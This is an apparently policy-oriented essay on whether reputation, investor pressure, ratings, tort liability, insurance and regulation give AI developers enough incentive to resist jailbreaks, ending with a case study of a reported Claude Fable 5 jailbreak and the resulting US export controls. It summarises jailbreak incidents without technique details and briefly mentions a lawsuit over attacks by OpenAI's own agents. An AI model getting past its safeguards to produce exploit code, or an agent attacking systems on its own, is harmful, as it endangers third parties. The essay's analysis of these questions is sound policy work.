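Most safeguard failures leave much less public evidence. Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Contractors needed no jailbreak to avoid the classifiers, and few people outside the company could have discovered the gap.

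| Failure | Type | How the public learned of it | What weakened the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Missing safeguard | Users posted the images | Little sign that customers left |
| Anthropic's contractor traffic | Missing safeguard | Anthropic disclosed it | Outsiders could not easily have found it |
| The weapons jailbreak reported to xAI | Jailbreak | A researcher described the report ten months later | The company did not respond |
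| The reported Fable 5 jailbreak | Jailbreak | The US government intervened | Experts disputed how serious it was |

The developer often controls what the public learns about actual misuse, because it holds the records. Anthropic regularly publishes cases in which people misused Claude. The company calls these its most notable and novel examples, according to a September 2026 story carried by WDBO, so readers can't tell from them how common misuse is. Publishing them also puts Anthropic's name in news stories about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that coverage.

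Reputation can therefore punish the wrong developer. If customers judge safety by counting incidents, the company that searches hardest for failures and reports them most honestly looks the least safe, while the weakest developer may look better because nobody has investigated it.

### What companies tell investors

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 contains 69,800 words on risks to the business, more than four times as many as Meta's did, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). These risks include misuse. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would suffer if its safeguards failed to stop bad actors from causing damage. Anthropic also said that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping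 regulation.

The industry-wide risk gives each developer some reason to care about safety, but each receives only part of the benefit of its own efforts. Suppose an incident at any of four developers would cost each of them the same amount. If one developer eliminates its own risk of causing an incident, it receives a quarter of the benefit, and its three competitors receive the rest without paying for it.

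SpaceX also told investors that Grok's looser modes could lead to lawsuits and reputational damage. Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, it also acknowledged that it had lost access to certain markets.

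These statements don't prove that investors demand better safeguards. US law requires companies selling shares to disclose important risks, and a long list helps protect them if shareholders later sue. As Satter and colleagues note, companies don't necessarily expect everything on the list to happen. The warnings usually don't include a probability or a cost, so investors can't use them to work out how much of the shares' risk better safeguards would remove.

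The reserve is better evidence because SpaceX had to state an amount. But even if the entire $500 million were for Grok's images, it would be about 0.03% of the $1.77 trillion valuation that Huxiu reports was planned for the company's June 2026 share sale. A change that small would be indistinguishable from an ordinary day's movement in the share price. The reserve is also a legal cost, so it doesn't measure lost customers.

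Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to cover harm that could affect shareholders. It would cover a cyberattack on a hospital only to the extent that the developer might pay for the damage or lose business, so even an honest prospectus can leave out most of the harm to others.

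Investors who wanted stronger safeguards would have limited power to demand them. Musk controls shareholder votes at SpaceX, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Anthropic's arrangements also protect it from shareholders who might want it to cut safeguards and increase sales.

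Restrictions can harm a company's reputation too. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the resulting dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. The dispute is about permitted uses rather than jailbreaks, but an investor worried about reputation might reasonably want fewer restrictions.

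### Public ratings as a remedy

Ratings could expose weak safeguards before a scandal does. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has used a panel of outside experts to grade developers since 2024. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the institute's Summer 2026 index, which looked at how companies handle reports and bounties, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment. It gave Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

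SpaceXAI's low grade fits both its handling of reports and the weakness of Grok 4.5. The top grades are less useful to a buyer who cares about jailbreaks, because Google received the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI even though FAR.AI found its model far easier to break. The index grades how well a company assesses many kinds of risk, so a company can earn a C+ and still sell a model that is easy to break.

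A rating of jailbreak resistance would require independent attacks on each new model. It should report the estimated attack cost for each domain rather than the number of jailbreaks people have reported, because a developer could lower that number by making reporting difficult.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to supply some of the missing information. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one public standard and notify every affected developer at the same time. Researchers could publish after a limited embargo, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how often each model failed and how quickly its developer fixed it. A coalition of university researchers made a start in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities.

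If a jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, publishing it in full may never be safe. The clearinghouse would then have to publish the result and keep the method secret. It would also depend on developers' cooperation, and those with the worst safeguards have the least to gain from taking part.

### What reputation adds to the private share

Suppose misuse of the hypothetical developer's model causes $2 billion of harm, and there is a one-in-four chance that the public learns of it, considers it serious and connects it to the developer. If that happens and customers cut their purchases by 4% for a year, the developer loses $40 million in profit. Its expected loss is therefore $10 million, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its private share.

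That isn't enough to make the developer start spending on jailbreak resistance. Reputation alone would reach the 2.5% threshold only if customers withdrew purchases worth 20% of a year's sales whenever they learned of such a case. If a failure were as public as Grok's, 5% would be enough. There is no good evidence that customers have reacted that strongly to harm done to strangers.

A regular rating might give developers a stronger incentive than an occasional scandal, because it could reduce sales every year for a developer with weak safeguards. If a poor rating reduced annual sales by 1%, the developer would lose $10 million a year in profit. That equals 2.5% of the $400 million in yearly harm expected without safeguards, five times what the occasional scandal adds. The incentive would be strongest for a company such as Anthropic, which courts business customers by emphasising safety, and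 weakest for one whose customers chose it for its lack of limits.

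## Working out what liability adds

A stranger harmed through a jailbreak can sue the developer, even though they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. If they win, the developer pays directly for part of the harm. The claim would usually rest on tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injured them or damaged their property, even without a contract between them.

American tort law comes mostly from state judges, so a claim that succeeds in one state may fail in another. States already disagree about whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that states could also disagree about liability for AI misuse.

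### Lawsuits over misuse and over agents

The closest current cases involve mass shootings, including the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the plaintiff in the Florida State case alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI responds that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a further dispute over whether the First Amendment protects the company.

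A larger group of cases followed the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight victims and injured 27 people. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits over OpenAI's alleged role. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

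The issue in these suits is whether a developer is liable for a crime that one of its users committed, which is also the central question after a jailbreak. But the plaintiffs don't have to show that anyone got past ChatGPT's safeguards, so they could win without a court deciding how much jailbreak resistance a developer owes the public.

Cases about agents acting on their own differ from jailbreak cases because the developer can't blame a criminal user. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one such suit, over attacks by OpenAI's own agents. A win for the plaintiff in that kind of case might not help victims of jailbreaks.

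Other suits concern users harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a federal judge refused in 2025 to dismiss one such case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company settled it and four related cases in January 2026. Those victims knew which chatbot was involved and had the conversations as evidence, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may have neither advantage.

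### A patient's claim against the developer

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks an AI model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a lasting injury because the ambulance has to go to another hospital. To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the model's developer had a duty to take care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of injury.

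Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A judge can rule that no duty exists in a whole category of cases if allowing such claims would do the community more harm than good. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have a driving licence. Some people in the AI industry want a similar exemption for developers when criminals misuse their models. Ramakrishnan considers such an exemption indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty so that developers don't withdraw useful abilities.

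**Breach.** A developer breaches its duty if it takes less than reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant is careless if

*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. In the running example, the first $10 million of safeguards prevents $200 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. A court that knew all the numbers would require the public optimum of $53 million.

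Juries rarely do this calculation. They hear a broad instruction to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Independent tests could therefore help the patient. A developer would look bad if its model cost $102 to break while two competitors' models had withstood the same attacks. If the attacker had broken one of the two stronger models, that alone would be weak evidence of carelessness, because no developer can block every jailbreak.

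**Causation** is probably the hardest step. The patient first has to learn that the attacker used an AI model, and which one. In the ransomware attack on British schools described earlier, even professional investigators could not identify the model.

The patient must also show that the attack would not have succeeded without the model's help. The developer can reply that the attacker would have used a competitor's model or an open-weight one. This defence is stronger when many models are easy to break, so one developer's weak safeguards can help protect another from being sued.

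In the past, courts often did not hold a careless company liable if a criminal had deliberately caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues say the modern trend is to excuse the company only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers would struggle to argue that, because they themselves publish warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Finally, the patient must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. If the developer skipped a test, nobody may know whether it would have found this jailbreak. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of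 carelessness is strong.

The patient can claim damages for physical injury. People who lost only money or suffered only distress have weaker claims, because negligence law covers those losses only in limited circumstances, so a clinic that had to cancel appointments might recover nothing for lost income. Judges also sometimes limit damages when the total would be enormous.

Payment can take years or decades. A developer that discounts future costs at 8% a year would treat a $100 million payment expected in ten years as a cost of $46 million today. Most claims settle before judgment, usually for less than the full loss.

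But a lawsuit can also reveal what a company knew. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release the shooter's records with most redactions removed. Ramakrishnan cites research in which the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the payments did. Lawsuits may therefore matter partly because they help customers and regulators learn about failures.

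### From one claim to the private share

If victims can trace 10% of the harm to the right model, and half of those claims succeed with full compensation, the developer pays for 5% of the harm and the victims bear the rest.

In the running example, a 5% share leads the developer to spend about $4 million a year on safeguards, or nothing if the safeguards have a fixed cost of $7 million.

No one has measured either percentage for jailbreaks. They probably vary greatly with the type of harm. An attack that killed hundreds of people would lead to a long criminal investigation, and the police could demand records from every major developer. A small business that lost $20,000 would rarely get that much help, and a lawsuit might cost more than the business could win.

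### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts someone.

Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, including storing explosives in populated areas. They are unlikely to add AI to the list without new legislation. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them, and under one influential statement of the law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo makes a similar prediction in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, at least if judges see AI as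 socially useful.

Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. In some states, a plaintiff must show that a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to the Hand formula. In others, a plaintiff may only need to show that the product was less safe than consumers expect, which is closer to strict liability. It is unclear how safe consumers expect a chatbot to be when a user is deliberately trying to jailbreak it. Ramakrishnan adds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

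The table shows how much the developer in the running example would spend on safeguards under negligence and strict liability. It assumes that courts set the standard of reasonable care at $53 million and that a developer that meets it owes nothing for negligence.

| Rule | 5% of harm leads to a successful claim | 30% does | 100% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, paying for all proven harm | $4 million | $53 million | $53 million |
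| Negligence, paying only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented | $4 million | $25 million | $53 million |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $25 million | $53 million |

Product liability would resemble a negligence row or the strict liability row, depending on the state's test.

At 30%, a developer that must pay for all proven harm chooses to be careful, because it can spend $53 million on safeguards and owe nothing, while the cheapest careless option would cost $59 million in safeguards and expected damages. If it pays only for the harm that reasonable care would have prevented, being careless is cheaper, and it spends $25 million on safeguards. Calabresi's lenient approach to causation can therefore greatly increase spending on safeguards.

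At 5%, all three rules give the same result, because carelessness costs the developer only $18 million in total. It would rather pay the occasional victim than spend $53 million on safeguards. A lower standard could work better. If courts required only $15 million of safeguards and made a careless developer pay for all proven harm, the developer would comply, spending almost four times what it does under the $53 million standard.

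Strict liability has two advantages that the table leaves out. The court doesn't need to know how much a developer should spend, and more victims can win because they don't have to prove carelessness. The second advantage helps only victims who can identify the model. If they can trace only 10% of the harm, the private share can't exceed 10% even if every claim succeeds, and the developer would spend $10 million. If they could trace half the harm but won only half their claims, the share would be 25% and the developer would spend $22 million. Better tracing may therefore matter more than an easier standard of proof.

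Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, raises a further problem with negligence. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless, just as courts have said a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. This matters for jailbreaks because a developer may have used every known safeguard on a model that was still too dangerous to release.

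### When the harm exceeds the developer's money

A court can't collect money that a developer doesn't have. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that misuse of a model causes $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion, its expected loss is only $50 million, or 5% of that harm, even if every victim can sue and win.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award and so isn't fully deterred by them. If a smaller disaster would already bankrupt an AI developer, it would lose no more from one that caused $5 trillion in harm, so it has no additional financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

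Some developers could pay more than $50 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which would raise the share in this example to about 13%. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so other creditors might compete with the victims for that money. Smaller companies have much less. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026, according to Kahn.

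Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a judgment-proof developer better incentives than strict liability does, and illustrates this with a company that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion of harm. The first three columns below follow that example, and the last two add up the costs.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
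|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Under negligence, if courts required the advanced programme, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing. The basic programme would cost the developer $60 million, so negligence improves the outcome.

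However, the improvement may not be enough. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would return to the basic one, because $60 million is still less than $200 million. With these numbers, the developer would need at least $30 billion in assets to have a financial reason to meet that standard.

Liability could even make a developer more reckless. A company that has caused a disaster and expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in this position would race to build more powerful models.

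### Requiring insurance

A government could require developers to insure themselves against large claims. If the developer with $50 billion also had $100 billion of cover, victims of the trillion-dollar disaster would receive 15% of their losses instead of 5%.

Liability would affect an insured developer only through its premium. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of paying $100 billion costs an insurer $100 million a year on average. If better safeguards halved that chance, the insurer could reduce the premium by $50 million a year, but only if it could measure the improvement. If every developer pays the same premium, none of them saves money by making its model harder to jailbreak. Independent estimates of how much it costs to jailbreak each model would help insurers charge developers different premiums.

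Insurers have improved security before. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make two-factor authentication a standard precaution. Companies could show fairly easily whether they had adopted it, whereas jailbreak resistance is harder to show because it changes with each new model and attack.

Many insurers are now retreating from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The exclusions affect many businesses that use AI but don't develop it. These businesses may ask developers for more reliable models, but they have little reason to ask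 for protection against jailbreaks that harm strangers.

New companies are trying to fill the gap. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, written by someone who works for one of them, names four start-ups that offer AI insurance or help other insurers price it. The post leaves open whether these start-ups will reduce harm or mainly protect their customers from legal claims.

The largest risks may be too big for any insurer. As Nolan reports, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

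Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability either. A developer that victims can't successfully sue has little to insure against, and a policy that covers only the developer's own losses would pay the patient nothing.

Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay for insurance twice. An injured patient may already have health insurance, but the developer would also insure against the same injury and raise its prices to cover the premiums. This extra cost could outweigh the safety benefit where strict liability prevents few injuries. The argument is weaker for victims without insurance and for disasters that ordinary policies don't cover.

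### Charging competitors or punishing near misses

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer goes bankrupt, its competitors pay the liabilities it can't, with riskier developers paying a larger share. American states use a similar system for insurance companies, where surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

If four developers could each pay $50 billion, victims of the trillion-dollar disaster could receive $200 billion, or 20% of their losses. But the developer that caused it would still lose only $50 billion, or 5% of those losses. The extra incentive has to come from its competitors, who would now have a reason to share safety methods, insist on outside audits and pressure the weakest company.

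Friedman admits that a developer might take more risks if others will pay, and suggests charging the others only after the developer has spent everything it has. A bigger difficulty for jailbreak resistance is deciding who is risky. Friedman suggests a formula based on things such as computing power, model size and revenue, but under it a large developer with strong safeguards could pay more than a small one whose model is easy to jailbreak. Adding a measure of how hard each model is to jailbreak would reduce the problem.

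Another proposal is to punish smaller incidents that could have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, because ordinary damages can't deter harm too large for a company or its insurer to pay for.

In the trillion-dollar example, $950 million of the expected harm falls outside the developer's ability to pay. If a near miss has a one-in-ten chance each year, an award of $9.5 billion for each one would add the missing $950 million to the developer's expected liability. The developer could pay such an award and survive.

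Courts would find such an award hard to justify. They normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the near miss caused $100 million of harm, this award would be 95 times the ordinary damages. A jury would also have to estimate how likely a disaster had been. When a developer blocks an attack before anyone is hurt, there is usually no victim who could sue.

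Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that a legislature could create instead. Under one, a developer's directors could have to pay personally if the developer causes a catastrophe that it might have avoided with a precaution a comparable competitor already used. This would suit jailbreak resistance well, because independent tests have shown that some developers lack protection that others have. Directors also have their own money to lose, even when bankruptcy limits the company's liability.

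### Why developers might test less

Some developers may stay silent about reported jailbreaks because they fear creating evidence for plaintiffs. The same fear can discourage developers from testing their models and keeping usage records. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious drawbacks of liability, because governments and the public rely heavily on developers to find out what their models can do.

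The temptation could be strong. In the running example, a developer that spends $4 million on safeguards still leaves $283 million a year in expected harm. If better records let victims trace 20% of that harm instead of 10%, the private share would rise from 5% to 10%. Keeping those records would then cost the developer an extra $14 million a year in liability, more than three times its safeguards budget.

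Under negligence, a developer can also use its records to show that it was careful. Strict liability removes that benefit, though evidence of recklessness could still lead to punitive damages. Because neither rule removes the problem, Ramakrishnan proposes extra penalties for failing to investigate and disclose harm, and ultimately wants laws that require developers to test their models and let independent experts check the results.

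The ability to trace attacks can also affect how a developer releases a model. If the developer hosts the model, its records may show who planned an attack, whereas if it publishes the files, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore encourage developers to publish the files, which is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability does this more than negligence, because under negligence a jury could treat the open release itself as careless.

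### What strict liability could discourage

Strict liability might instead stop developers from publishing open-weight models, a danger that Kahn also raises. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer $10 million, gives other people $50 million of benefits and causes $20 million of harm. Society would gain $40 million from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million, so it would keep the model to itself. Under negligence, it could publish without paying for the harm if the release was reasonable.

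Whether strict liability leads to too many open releases or too few depends on how often victims can trace an attack to the model used. A well-known company with a widely used model may expect lawsuits, while a small or foreign developer may not expect anyone to collect damages.

Hosted models face a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from someone's crypto wallet. A developer liable for every such theft might stop the model from teaching many honest students. Strict liability could therefore increase false positives as well as jailbreak resistance.

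Weil's answer is to subsidise AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer treats a particular request. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model answered, but would pay damages only if the model answered and someone misused the help. This objection is strongest for requests that are usually harmless. It is weaker for requests such as detailed help with a biological weapon, because society loses little when the model refuses them.

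### When partial liability is better

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that making a company pay for all the harm isn't always best, even if it can afford to. In the paper's model, a bank and an attacker both use AI to search for flaws in the bank's software. The bank, which may get access first, repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one.

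Greater liability makes the bank search harder for flaws. The attacker then expects the flaws to disappear and hurries to use them. The bank's extra spending can cost more than the harm it prevents, so partial liability can be better for society than full liability.

The best level of liability depends on how long the bank has the AI to itself. During that time the attacker can't respond by hurrying, so a longer head start justifies at least as much liability as a shorter one. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best. But a longer head start also delays access for everyone else, and this drawback can make a shorter head start with partial liability the better choice.

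Gans's argument is about the bank's liability for failing to protect itself, so it doesn't show that AI developers should pay for only part of the harm from jailbreaks. A similar race could occur if criminals rushed to use a jailbreak before the developer blocked it. Even then, the best share of the harm for the developer to pay might be well above 5%. In the running example, most of the benefit to society comes from raising that share to about 25%, so partial liability may be enough to get a developer to provide much better protection.

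### Proposals in the United States

California moved away from liability when it passed its main AI safety law, SB 53. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that focused on making companies liable for harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and caps financial penalties at $1 million.

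Some members of Congress want to go further. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models. They also wanted to deter attacks by rogue agents, which would need different rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, focuses on models' unintended actions. Ramakrishnan also mentions the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability.

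Lawmakers addressing misuse would have to decide whether a developer is liable when a criminal defeats reasonable safeguards. Making the developer pay in every case would be strict liability, which risks leading developers to block too many legitimate requests. If the developer pays only when its safeguards were inadequate, courts will need a way to judge jailbreak resistance.

### The European Union's new rules

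The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but they don't have to prove that its maker was careless. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

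The Directive addresses several of the obstacles in the hospital example. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's claim is likely to be right. A maker can't reduce what it owes for a defect merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

A jailbreak would count as a defect only if a court found the model less safe than people were entitled to expect, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A model that anyone could break for $100 would be harder to defend in court than one that had withstood weeks of expert attacks.

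The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so the injured patient could sue but the hospital could not recover its lost income. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so the Directive may not cover some open-weight models.

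The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems sue for compensation, but withdrew it. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision. Negligence claims against developers therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

Even the new rules on evidence help victims only after they have identified a developer to sue. A victim must present a plausible claim against that developer before a court will order it to disclose its records, but an attacker who used a stolen account or a private copy of an open-weight model may have left no evidence of which developer's model they used.

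## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

A government can penalise a developer before anyone is harmed, so the penalty doesn't depend on a victim learning which model an attacker used. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

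### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected organisations. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about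 the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details of the problem and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

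The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

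On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks described the jailbreak as a way around the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had fully unlocked those abilities. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this within days, foreign adversaries could too.

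Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

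Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. The best-informed outsider was Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and served on the Cyber Safety Review Board. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Amazon's researchers had obtained only help that defenders need every day. She had read the researchers' report because Anthropic sent it to her. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by her account her colleagues hadn't yet read the report.

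Anthropic's own description of the jailbreak also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code. It called the jailbreak a borderline case involving routine defensive work, and security teams do often write proof-of-concept exploits to understand a flaw (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). But Anthropic's published rules list exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should block, so its comparison with weaker models is a stronger defence than its claim that the work was routine.

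The government has provided less evidence that can be checked. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issues export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

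Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells rival models through its cloud service. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes analysts who suspect that Amazon didn't mind seeing a competitor suffer a setback. But Amazon mostly had a financial interest in Anthropic doing well, since it raised the recorded value of its Anthropic holding by about $50.5 billion that quarter (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Whatever Amazon's motive, a competitor's report could get a product withdrawn within about a day, so officials need to reproduce such findings themselves.

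### Had anyone found a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic said on 12 June and again on 30 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI had jailbroken the model for long agent tasks within days.

Both statements can be true, because "universal" refers to how many kinds of attack a jailbreak works for, whereas CNAS describes the length of task over which AISI's jailbreak could keep working. The jailbreak might have worked throughout a long task, but only for some kinds of attack. CNAS calls AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 universal but doesn't use the word for the one against Fable 5. The most likely reading is that AISI had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak without completing one.

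AISI's result may well have been more worrying than Amazon's. Anthropic had published the AISI result before the order, and the US government doesn't seem to have treated it as a reason to stop the launch.

### What Anthropic did to get the model back

The classifier that Anthropic added after the order blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives. However, Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests in Anthropic's apps, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the classifier mostly changed which model performed these tasks.

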